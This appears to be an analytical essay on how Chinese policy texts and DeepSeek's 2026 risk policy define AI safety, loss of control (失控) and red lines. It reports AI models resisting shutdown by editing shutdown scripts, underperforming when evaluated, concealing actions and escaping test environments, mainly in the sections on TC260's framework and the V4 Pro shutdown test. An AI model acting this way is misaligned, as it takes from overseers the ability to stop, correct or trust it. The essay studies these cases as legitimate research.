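The standard is only one kind of official text, and "AI safety" may mean more in others. In Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, the argument has four premises:

1. Until about 2023, officials who wrote about AI and 安全 mostly meant political stability, national security and control of content. The CAC required "safety/security evaluations" of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, mainly to stop the spread of politically sensitive material and protect citizens' economic and social rights.
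2. Leading Chinese scientists took up catastrophic risk. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves beyond human abilities. It predicted catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, spoke about the dangers more often and more urgently from 2023.
3. Such scientists influence the leadership. Gao once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, and officials consult academics more than company executives.
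4. The leadership's own language then changed. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to supervise AI safety.

The first premise is not disputed. The third is partly guesswork, and Sheehan admitted to Colville that outsiders have to infer whether Yao's warnings reach China's top leaders. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth.

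Sheehan concludes from the sentence's position that it refers to large-scale threats to the public, not to forbidden speech. The Party placed it in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a different section. His reading is sensible, but the clause immediately before the sentence concerns cybersecurity, so the sentence could also refer to attacks on AI systems.

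The explanations that followed differed. An official commentary mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan accepts that this left the Party's exact concerns unclear, and claims only that official use of "AI safety" had begun to include the catastrophic risks that Western researchers discuss.

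### The China Media Project's reply

The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, answered in a 2025 essay, also by Colville. His main example is the industry pledge of December 2024, which Western readers had taken as a sign of agreement. His reasoning also has several steps:

1. The companies promised to test for "safety and security" without specifying the risks, so readers must find the meaning elsewhere.
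2. The standard on generative AI had been in preparation since February 2024, so the signatories knew about it, and ten of the 17 contributed to it.
3. Violations of socialist core values come first in that standard.
4. A set of sample test questions, partly by a body involved in the drafting, shows how widely testers may apply these categories. It treats democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity and allows that academic research or public art could be terrorism.
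5. Chatbots from these companies behave accordingly.

Colville concludes that the signatories probably understood "safety" as a Party-led project that puts political security first.

The first step is correct. In the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to test large models mainly for understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and for their performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Singer wrote that both this pledge and the Seoul commitments promise red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) to find "severe threats". The pledge promises red-teaming, but not for that purpose. Singer appears to have attributed the Seoul text's aim to the pledge, the mistake Colville warns about.

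The second and third steps are weaker. The standard's list of drafters supports the figure of ten companies if Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud subsidiaries are counted as their parent companies. But the pledge doesn't mention socialist core values or the standard either, and a company can use "safety" in different senses when it files a chatbot with regulators and when it signs a pledge. The signatories also promised research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which is closer to Western concerns than any of the 31 risks. The expanded pledge of July 2025 replaced that wording with a promise to prevent abuse in high-risk settings, still without mentioning weapons.

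For the last step, Colville asked three chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's model recommended both government-sponsored programmes and others. The answers fit the standard, but this is a small test with only one question. It shows that the companies control content, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show what else they test for.

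Three analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argue in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that China's government defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. Their evidence is about the state's use of AI for censorship, policing and the courts. It shows a lot about the government's priorities but doesn't establish what 安全 means in a particular document.

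### Texts from 2025 and 2026

Official guidance has since moved in the direction Sheehan described. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) thought this was not only for foreign readers, partly because TC260 released the text at a domestic cybersecurity event even though a United Nations meeting was only a week away.

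Framework 3.0 is more explicit. In its principles, TC260 calls for active study of 灾难性风险的共识性准则, common principles on catastrophic risk. This phrase cannot refer to content control, since 灾难性 ("catastrophic") would be a strange word for forbidden speech. The preface also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond human prediction and control. However, the framework commits only to studying principles, and the passage does not define catastrophic risk or set a deadline. The framework still lists illegal output as a risk, so it uses "AI safety" in both the older and the broader sense.

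The rules and tests that companies face have changed less. The 2025 standard no longer includes the passage on weapons and deception. The benchmark that Chen describes will probably cover the same risks as the standard, because both list 31 risks in five categories and the centre building the benchmark helped to draft the standard. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that political content has been the main concern of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. The additions to these rules that Sheehan (2026) describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* are labels for AI-generated content, limits on companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents, none of which is a test for catastrophic abilities.

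DeepSeek's December 2026 policy provides for such tests. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) translates its four areas of risk as "cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control". Manipulation may overlap with the standard's "false and harmful information", but the other three have no counterpart among the 31 risks. DeepSeek also helped draft the standard and signed the 2024 pledge. Its work on the content rules clearly did not prevent it from adopting a second meaning of safety, although the 2026 policy can't show what the company meant by safety in 2024.

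The Chinese title of DeepSeek's policy does not contain 安全. DeepSeek calls the policy's subject 系统性风险 ("systemic risks") and, in the passage that National Business Daily reproduces, also calls it 前沿风险 ("frontier risks"). A researcher who searches Chinese titles for "AI safety" would find the pledge and TC260's frameworks but miss DeepSeek's policy.

### Comparing a Chinese safety evaluation with a US one

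A Chinese safety evaluation is equivalent to one under a US frontier safety framework only if it addresses the severe risks that those frameworks cover. Before treating the two as equivalent, a reader should check the following points:

- **Risks.** A report that refers to 31 risks almost certainly follows the national standard. Terms such as 网络攻击 (cyberattack), 化学 (chemical), 生物 (biological) and 失控 (loss of control) suggest a broader evaluation. The date matters too, because US lists also change: Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced additional areas of risk for Google DeepMind.
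- **Measurement.** A 合格率, or "qualified rate", is the share of answers without prohibited content. A 能力评测, or "capability evaluation", measures what a model can do. A model can score very well on the first and still have dangerous abilities.
- **Version tested.** A test of a finished app with all its filters reveals little about a model whose weights anyone can download. According to Liu, DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the safeguards on its own servers, because users who download the weights do not receive those safeguards. The national standard also measures the model's direct output, so testing without filters does not by itself indicate a search for catastrophic risks.
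- **Consequences.** A filing assessment determines whether a service complies with the standard. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company will not go ahead with a release if it finds the risk unacceptable.
- **Evidence.** Sheehan argues that American officials cannot simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they are testing for a risk, although detailed discussion often reveals whether they have thought seriously about it. With a company's evaluation, the equivalent is to look for published methods and results.

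American developers also test whether their models produce hateful, sexual or otherwise forbidden material, and often report the results in the document released with a new model. Those results are the right comparison for a Chinese filing assessment that covers only content, with the political questions counted separately.

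## How Chinese texts speak of losing control of AI

失控 (*shikong*) is the hardest of the four risks in DeepSeek's policy to trace across documents. Yicai Global translates it as "loss of control", as does TC260 in a heading of Framework 3.0. But Chinese writers also use the word for skidding cars and runaway warehouse robots, and they often don't use it when describing a model that resists shutdown.

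### Five expressions for control and its failure

| Chinese | Literal sense | Usual English | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 | Lose control | Loss of control; out of control | Control has failed, over anything from a car to an AI system |
| 脱离人类控制 | Leave human control | Escape from human control; loss of human control | AI that people used to control and no longer do |
| 行为偏离预期 | Behaviour departs from what was expected | Unexpected or unintended behaviour | A system that does something its makers did not plan |
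| 可控 | Can be controlled | Controllable | A property of a system, a risk or a procedure |
| 安全可控 | Safe (or secure) and controllable | Safe and controllable; secure and controllable | An official aim |

The word 失控 does not specify who loses control of what. Its grammatical subject is usually the thing that is out of control. For example, 车辆失控 means that a vehicle has gone out of control, though an English speaker would more often say that the driver lost control of it. A translator who follows the Chinese too closely can therefore turn AI失控 into "AI loses control", which wrongly implies that the AI had been in charge. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes an English passage from Framework 2.0 that contains this mistake in the phrase "incidents where AI loses control".

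The glossary comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the entry on 失控 and found no established definition in Chinese writing of the word as applied to AI. Li says the word generally means either that a thing stops working as rules or people require, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. His proposed definition for AI covers both meanings. A system is 失控 if it does not run according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

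That "or" makes the definition very broad. A chatbot that invents a court case meets the first condition, although its operator can switch it off in seconds. Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to fund, train, equip or support the group and also to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts. If an AI agent broke into a computer during a legitimate task, the company that equipped and directed it might well have overall control, but it would not have effective control because nobody ordered the break-in.

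脱离人类控制 is more specific than 失控 because it names humans as the ones who had control. "Escape from human control" is a fair translation, but it suggests a plan more strongly than the Chinese does, since 脱离 can also describe a satellite leaving its orbit.

The difficult word in 行为偏离预期 is 预期, which can mean "expected" or "intended". Tsinghua CISS uses both senses in the same entry, first for things that cannot develop "in an expected direction" and then for AI that does not follow "human-intended objectives". 预期 is usually translated as "intended" in the name of the car standard 预期功能安全. The difference matters when a model cheats on a test, because its developers may have expected the behaviour if earlier models also cheated, even though they did not intend it.

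The meaning of 可控 ("controllable") depends on the noun it describes. In Framework 3.0, TC260 applies it to risks that regulators can keep within limits, to a regulatory "sandbox" for trying out new products, and to the operation of models. Only the last of these concerns people's control over an AI system. Liu uses the negative, 不可控 ("uncontrollable"), for risks that can arise even when a model follows instructions. She writes that open release brings more of these risks because DeepSeek has less influence over what people do with weights they have downloaded.

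安全可控 is an older political phrase. China's National Security Law of 2015 makes it an aim for core technology, infrastructure and data. Translators usually render it there as "secure and controllable", and one concern behind it is dependence on foreign suppliers. Xinhua reports 确保安全可控 ("ensure that AI is safe and controllable") as part of the guiding principle of Framework 3.0. Geopolitechs uses "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" for the announcement of version 2.0. None of these phrases specifies who should have control or how to test it, so they are weak evidence that a writer has runaway AI in mind.

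### What is out of control in Framework 3.0

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported that TC260 added a principle on 失控 (loss of control) in version 2.0 of its framework. The principle's heading, 可信应用、防范失控, is the same in version 3.0, where the official English is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control".

The text under the heading has changed, however. In version 2.0, which Tsinghua CISS quotes, TC260 called for strict prevention of 失控 risks "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". In version 3.0, TC260 calls for better prevention of prominent risks such as 智能体行为失控 (agents whose behaviour is out of control), and proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Both versions end with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times.

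The headings are the same in both versions, but the wording of these paragraphs is narrower in version 3.0. The change probably reflects the spread of agents, which had become ordinary products by 2026. It does not show that TC260 had become less worried about human survival, because version 3.0 includes that danger in its first principle.

In its detailed section on agents, TC260 lists four kinds of risk: abuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning (including misunderstanding an instruction or drifting from the right course), attacks through the tools an agent calls, and faults in its memory. An agent could get out of control through any of them, but none of the four entries contains 失控, the term TC260 uses in its principle. Someone who searches for that term will therefore not find these risks.

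TC260 does not define 行为失控 in the principle either. A Chinese white paper on agent safety, quoted by Tsinghua CISS, defines it as an agent departing from its preset behaviour because of a mismatched objective, a failure to manage resources or "evolutionary drift", with unpredictable physical consequences. Apart from the physical consequences, this is very close to 行为偏离预期. Framework 3.0 puts the two expressions under different headings, but Chinese writers do not consistently distinguish them.

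失控 appears again in the section on robots and other machines with bodies, where TC260 discusses groups of machines in warehouses, factories and road traffic, and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The dangers it names include 单体失控 (a single unit going out of control), flaws in the rules by which the machines coordinate, infiltration by hostile units, and faults that spread from one machine to the next. These could cause a chain of accidents or paralyze a whole system. A broken sensor could start this even if the robot had no goal of its own.

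For the most extreme case, TC260 uses 脱离人类控制 (escape from human control). The phrase appears at the start of the classification of risks, in a sentence saying that AI's effects on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethics "may even" (甚至可能) include 衍生 risks such as this one. The official English calls this class of risks "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. TC260 therefore places escape among AI's wider effects on society, but lists the behaviour through which a model might escape under the technical defects of models.

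### Refusing shutdown under another heading

In its entry on 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour deviating from expectations"), TC260 writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

An accompanying box describes reported cases. Some models refused to shut down and kept working after changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and human intervention, and that it challenges the "controllability" and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of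 AI.

Most English-speaking researchers would describe this as loss of control, or at least as an early sign of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* covers both circumventing shutdown and behaving strategically under evaluation. But neither the entry nor the box contains 失控 or 脱离人类控制, so a search of the Chinese text for either term misses the most concrete discussion of the subject in these pages. A search of an English translation for "loss of control" would find it only if the translator had added the phrase.

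TC260's classification of this behaviour has a parallel in English. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events into three degrees: "deviation" (a literal translation of 偏离) causes some harm or inconvenience, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. But the *Playbook* grades events by how bad and lasting their consequences are, while TC260 classifies risks by their source. If a model hides its abilities from evaluators, TC260 counts that as 偏离 whatever happens next, while in the *Playbook* it might lead to any of the three degrees.

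The language of expectations can also describe serious problems. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article describes AI that develops goals at odds with human expectations. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

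The line between the two headings has also moved. The passage from version 2.0 that Tsinghua CISS quotes describes a future scenario of "self-awareness" and escape from human control, in which an AI acquires outside resources on its own, then copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. A year later, TC260 lists unauthorised acquisition of resources as one of the ways a model may depart from what was expected. A researcher who searched each version only for the phrase 脱离人类控制 would miss the new entry.

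Other Chinese organisations also divide the subject without using "loss of control" as a heading. The Shanghai AI Lab's risk report (Chen et al.) has separate categories for "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and strategic deception.

### DeepSeek's definition beside the European one

DeepSeek's definition is closer to the English one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Liu paraphrases DeepSeek's definition as 人类有可能丧失可靠引导、无法修改或关停模型能力 (humans may lose the ability to guide a model reliably and be unable to modify it or shut it down). The EU code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

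| EU code | Liu's wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| humans | 人类 | None |
| losing | 丧失 | Liu adds 有可能, "may" |
| the ability to | 能力 | None; Chinese grammar puts it last |
| reliably | 可靠 | In Liu's sentence it applies only to guiding |
| direct | 引导 | Closer to "guide" or "steer" |
| modify | 修改 | Liu puts 无法, "unable to", before it |
| shut down | 关停 | Also the usual word for closing factories |
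| a model | 模型 | None |

The position of "reliably" changes which cases count as loss of control. The European wording includes a model that people can shut down only some of the time. Read literally, Liu's sentence would cover only a model that people cannot shut down at all. But her sentence is awkward in Chinese, because it combines "lose the ability" with "unable to" (无法). Without 无法, it would read smoothly and match the European definition almost word for word. Most likely DeepSeek wrote something like that and Liu added 无法 when she condensed it.

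The rest of the policy also parallels the EU code. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek has the same four but leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. Liu describes manipulation as using persuasion and deception on a large scale to influence people's 行为或信念 (behaviour or beliefs), and the European definition also includes persuasion, deception and "human behaviour or beliefs". According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes autonomous self-replication and self-improvement. The EU code lists both among the possible sources of loss of control.

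Translating the Chinese phrase back into English to look for its source (back-translation) can show that two definitions have the same structure. Three verbs in the same order, together with "reliably" and "lose the ability", are much less likely to be a coincidence than "shut down" alone, which would prove nothing because anyone who writes about control is likely to mention it. The parallel in the definition of manipulation makes coincidence even less likely.

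The shared definition cannot show how the wording reached DeepSeek. The company may have used the EU code, a Chinese translation of it, another developer's safety framework that follows the code, or a Chinese source. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, but that framework could itself have drawn on European wording. A citation in the policy, or an unusual Chinese phrase that it shares with only one of these sources, would be better evidence than any English version. The shared definition also does not show that DeepSeek has accepted the duties that European rules attach to it.

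The method can also mislead, because a translator who knows the EU code may choose the familiar word "direct" for 引导, which makes the result look like a perfect match. Language models can do the same if the code was in their training data. For a fair test, the translator should not know which source the researcher suspects.

### The shutdown-script test

A week before DeepSeek published the policy, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) evaluated the company's flagship model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests for AI risks. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two agreed the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

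The evaluators tested the model through an interface, without access to its internal workings, both with and without additional guardrails (safeguards outside the model). They compared it with its April predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI. Loss of control was one of the five areas they tested, along with cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and harmful manipulation.

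In the shutdown test that Faisal (2026) describes in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, evaluators gave the model a task in a work environment containing a script that would switch the model off once the task was done. The model rewrote or disabled the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case without guardrails, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and went on working.

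As Faisal points out, the public summary leaves out the number of cases, the prompts and the permissions the model had. If both percentages are exact and the groups were the same size, the smallest possible size is 25 cases each, with 10 altered scripts in one group and 3 in the other. If the groups were that small, chance could explain part of the gap.

A larger problem is that the model showed signs of detecting the test in 80% of the unguarded runs, according to Faisal. Concordia AI therefore advises interpreting the results cautiously. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or might play along with an obviously artificial story, so the results could err in either direction. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) gives the finding some support. It reported a month earlier that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest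 model able to disable software meant to shut it down.

TC260's term for what the test measures is 行为偏离预期. The behaviour almost exactly matches the description in the Framework 3.0 box, including the modified script. Concordia AI reports the result under "loss of control", which corresponds to 失控 in DeepSeek's policy, but it is only indirect evidence of 失控 as DeepSeek defines it. The test shows that one means of shutdown was unreliable in an artificial setting, without showing that people had no other way to stop the model.

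*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) sets out the three questions in DeepSeek's own evaluations: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards work. The 40% rate concerns the model's tendencies, and the drop to 12% concerns its safeguards. On capability, Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods.

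A model would probably need those abilities for 脱离人类控制, which the shutdown test did not measure. The English press nevertheless used the word "escape". Stan's (2026) headline, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, would lead a reader to expect an attempted breakout. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) uses similar words for Chinese policy in general. A Chinese journalist translating either headline back would naturally write 脱离人类控制, although DeepSeek calls the risk area 失控.

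The test also matters for remedies. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 of TC260's framework suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A model that edits its own shutdown script could weaken these controls without escaping.

### Choosing the English

"Loss of control" is the right translation of 失控 in DeepSeek's policy and in the heading of TC260's principle. Using it everywhere would make some passages sound more alarming than they are and change what others are about.

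| Chinese | What is out of control | Clearer English |
|---|---|---|
| 失控, as DeepSeek defines it | A model that people cannot reliably guide, modify or shut down | Loss of control |
| 智能体行为失控 | What an agent does | Agents behaving out of control |
| 单体失控 | One machine in a group | A single unit going out of control |
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Access to knowledge about weapons | Uncontrolled spread of weapons knowledge and capabilities |

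The last phrase comes from version 2.0, where the official English is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". A US safety framework would class terrorists' use of a model to get such knowledge as misuse, which could happen even if the model did exactly what its user asked. A researcher who counts "loss of control" in the English text would wrongly record both this phrase and the warehouse robot example as concern about AI autonomy.

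Avoiding the phrase "loss of control" can also cause errors. If a translator renders 失控 in DeepSeek's policy as "malfunction" or "runaway AI", English readers may not recognise it as a risk category that the EU code and several US frameworks also contain. The English text of version 2.0 that Tsinghua CISS quotes translates 失控风险 in the principle itself as "uncontrolled risks", which suggests risks that nobody is managing. The Chinese means the risk that AI gets out of control.

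It is safest for researchers to keep 失控 in brackets beside the English translation, and to search for terms that describe the behaviour as well as the name of the risk. Useful terms are 偏离预期 and 非预期 ("unexpected" or "unintended"), 关闭 and 关停 (both "shut down"), 欺骗 ("deceive"), 隐藏真实能力 ("hide real abilities") and 可中断性 ("interruptibility"). Framework 3.0 uses 关闭 for shutting down a model, while Liu's account of DeepSeek's policy uses 关停, so a search for only one verb would miss one of the documents.

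## Red lines and bottom lines

DeepSeek's policy names loss of control as a risk, but the company's response depends on another term, 红线 (*hongxian*, "red line"). DeepSeek may not release the weights of its most capable models unless the remaining risk is below a red line by a recorded margin. TC260 instead uses 底线 (*dixian*, "bottom line") in the principles of Framework 3.0, and the two terms carry very different commitments.

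### How Chinese regulators use the two words

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, and a bottom line is a minimum that somebody must uphold. Chinese officials used both terms long before they wrote about AI. The best-known red line is the 耕地红线, or farmland red line, under which the country must keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of arable land. A typical bottom line appears in a June 2026 National Business Daily headline, in which the financial regulator promises to 坚决守住不发生系统性金融风险底线, "resolutely hold the bottom line of no systemic financial risk".

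The farmland example shows that a red line can be a minimum rather than a ceiling. The country can cross this one only by losing land, and officials speak of 守住 ("holding") it just as they do of a bottom line. The terms differ mainly in emphasis, with 红线 stressing the step that someone must not take, such as building on a field, and 底线 stressing what has to survive, such as a working financial system.

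Crossing a red line doesn't always mean an activity has to stop, either. In 2020 Chinese regulators set 三道红线 ("three red lines") for property developers, limiting three financial ratios. One capped a developer's liabilities, excluding buyers' advance payments, at 70% of its assets. A company that crossed one line could still borrow, but its debt could grow by only 10% a year instead of 15%. Only a company that crossed all three was barred from adding debt.

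### Planning for the worst case

底线思维 (*dixian siwei*), literally "bottom-line thinking", means preparing for the worst case so that the minimum still holds. Xi Jinping has urged it on officials since 2013. In business English, "bottom-line thinking" suggests a preoccupation with profit, because the bottom line of a company's accounts shows what it earned. English has a closer sense in bargaining, where a seller's bottom line is the lowest price she will accept, but few readers will think of that when they read in a translated policy that AI companies must "strictly uphold the bottom line".

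The Chinese term can also cover much more than a single limit. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), applies 底线思维 to AI. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, takes an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident as the worst case. The 安全底线 ("safety bottom line") that Weng designs against it has three parts:

- transparency of algorithms, data flows and people's interaction with machines, so that investigators can establish responsibility after an accident;
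- prevention, through safety thresholds, worst-case planning and built-in redundancy;
- measures to stop harms such as energy consumption, "ethical debt" and social breakdown from passing to later generations.

A threshold is only one component of this bottom line, and most of the last part wouldn't belong in a frontier safety framework. The scheme is one scholar's proposal, not official doctrine. Still, readers can't assume that 安全底线 in a Chinese text means a measurable limit.

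### Thresholds, warnings and international red lines

阈值 (*yuzhi*, "threshold") is a scientific and engineering term for the value at which something starts to happen, and it doesn't imply a prohibition. METR similarly defines a capability threshold as a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A developer that has those mitigations ready can continue past the threshold.

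预警 (*yujing*) means "early warning". Shanghai AI Lab's researchers base their safety work on the AI-45° Law, and *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) turned early warning into a threshold called the "yellow line". This line comes before the red line and marks where a model's capabilities approach a dangerous level. Models below it would need only basic testing, and models above it stricter checks. The paper presented the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists 风险预警 ("risk early warning") alongside laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, so there the term means a system that people operate rather than a threshold.

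English-speaking researchers also use the term "red line". In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), it means a threshold at which the risk is too high for a developer to keep scaling or deploying a system. A developer whose system crosses it must pause and work out how to make the system safe. The paper adds that developers could set further red lines for open-sourcing decisions, which DeepSeek did two years later.

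International campaigners use "red line" to mean a limit that governments would enforce. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the organisation helped to launch in September 2025. The campaign asked governments to coordinate on enforceable boundaries around AI applications, capabilities and behaviours. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses the campaign alongside companies' capability thresholds and observes that the available definitions are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A Chinese company and an international campaign that both use the term "red line" would not necessarily forbid the same thing.

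### TC260's safety bottom line

TC260's principles contain 底线 twice and 红线 not at all. The first principle encourages innovation, a tolerant attitude to research, regulatory sandboxes and room for people to make and correct mistakes. It then sets the limit of that tolerance with 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the safety bottom line", and calls for prompt measures against a list of risks.

The fifth principle, on loss of control, uses the phrase 筑牢安全底线, "build a solid safety bottom line". Building a line differs slightly from holding an existing one, because it suggests that the line doesn't yet exist or isn't yet strong enough.

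Neither sentence specifies a capability or an act. The list of interests at risk implies that the bottom line concerns outcomes, but these range from violations of people's rights to the end of humanity, which is too broad for any test to show whether a model had reached the line. TC260 also doesn't specify the "measures" that would follow. In a comparison of commitments, 安全底线 belongs with general aims such as "ensure safety". Listing it as a Chinese threshold would attribute to TC260 a rule that it didn't write.

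### The red lines of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026, contains a much more specific set of red lines. Its name is easy to confuse with version 2.0 of TC260's framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to it for models whose weights anyone can download. Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer also known as Zhipu, jointly produced the companion. One passage in the companion discusses version 2.0 of TC260's framework, but its bibliography lists version 3.0.

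Tse and colleagues describe the red lines in the July framework as "unacceptable outcomes" and the yellow lines as early-warning indicators that call for stronger safeguards. The framework has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues used the term "red line thresholds" in a report that applied the framework's first version. They found that no model had crossed one, although most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

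"Outcome" and "threshold" are hard to reconcile at first. When a developer decides whether to release a model, an outcome such as a mass-casualty attack is still in the future, so whether the model crosses the red line depends on a forecast. The July framework bases this forecast on the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In an invented example, these might be a country with poorly protected power stations, a criminal group, and a model's skill at finding unknown software flaws. The same skill would be less dangerous if the power stations were well defended. Tse and colleagues make this explicit by adding a fourth factor, society's resilience. They conclude that the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on how well a society could cope at the time of release.

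They also explain why a red line should apply at a lower level of capability for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and well-resourced users can retrain the model to restore abilities the developer had suppressed.

The developer's release decision depends on which of three zones the model falls in. In the green zone, the developer releases the weights in full. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall the weights, and others have to respond, such as the platforms that host the files.

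DeepSeek adopted these red lines. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha, 2026), the company's analysis covers five kinds of red line in four areas of risk, using the same three factors. The numbers differ because DeepSeek treats chemical and biological risks as one area.

DeepSeek appears to have used the companion text as well. In Cheng's account of the policy, open weights speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, increase transparency, keep data under local governance, and complement closed systems with customisable defences, which reduces dependence on any single point of failure. Tse and colleagues give the same reasons in the same order. A match this long is unlikely to be a coincidence, although both texts could have a common source. The match makes the companion text a reasonable guide to what DeepSeek means by a red line. One important difference is that Tse and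 colleagues leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, while DeepSeek assesses open-weight models for it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

Guancha reported that DeepSeek's website no longer carried the policy on 4 December, so many readers will know it only from press accounts, of which Cheng's is the most detailed. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each model it plans to release with two groups of existing models: the strongest open-weight models and a "frontier reference set" of leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek then uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

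| Tier | Position | Before DeepSeek may release the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and the committee's approval |

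DeepSeek assigns a tier in each of the four risk areas, and an L3 in any area triggers the strictest rule. A model with mediocre overall scores could still be L3 for cyberattacks.

Under the L2 conditions, DeepSeek must complete the tests without guardrails but only has to "consider" (考虑) releasing the model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights last. DeepSeek must also prioritize mitigations that still work after release. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from training data one of the most durable, because a user can't reactivate an ability the model never learned.

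Press accounts disagree about how DeepSeek defines an L1 model. According to Cheng, it poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model; according to Liu, it is less capable; and according to Guancha, it scores lower on benchmarks. Liu's version is the most plausible. DeepSeek would have to estimate risks before it could compare them, but the tier is supposed to determine how much analysis a model needs.

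A model's tier can change as other companies release models. An unchanged DeepSeek model could go from L3 in January to L1 by June if a competitor published stronger weights. This leaves a gap, because DeepSeek doesn't need a red-line analysis for L1 models. If the strongest open-weight model already made a serious attack easy, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would get only the ordinary assessment.

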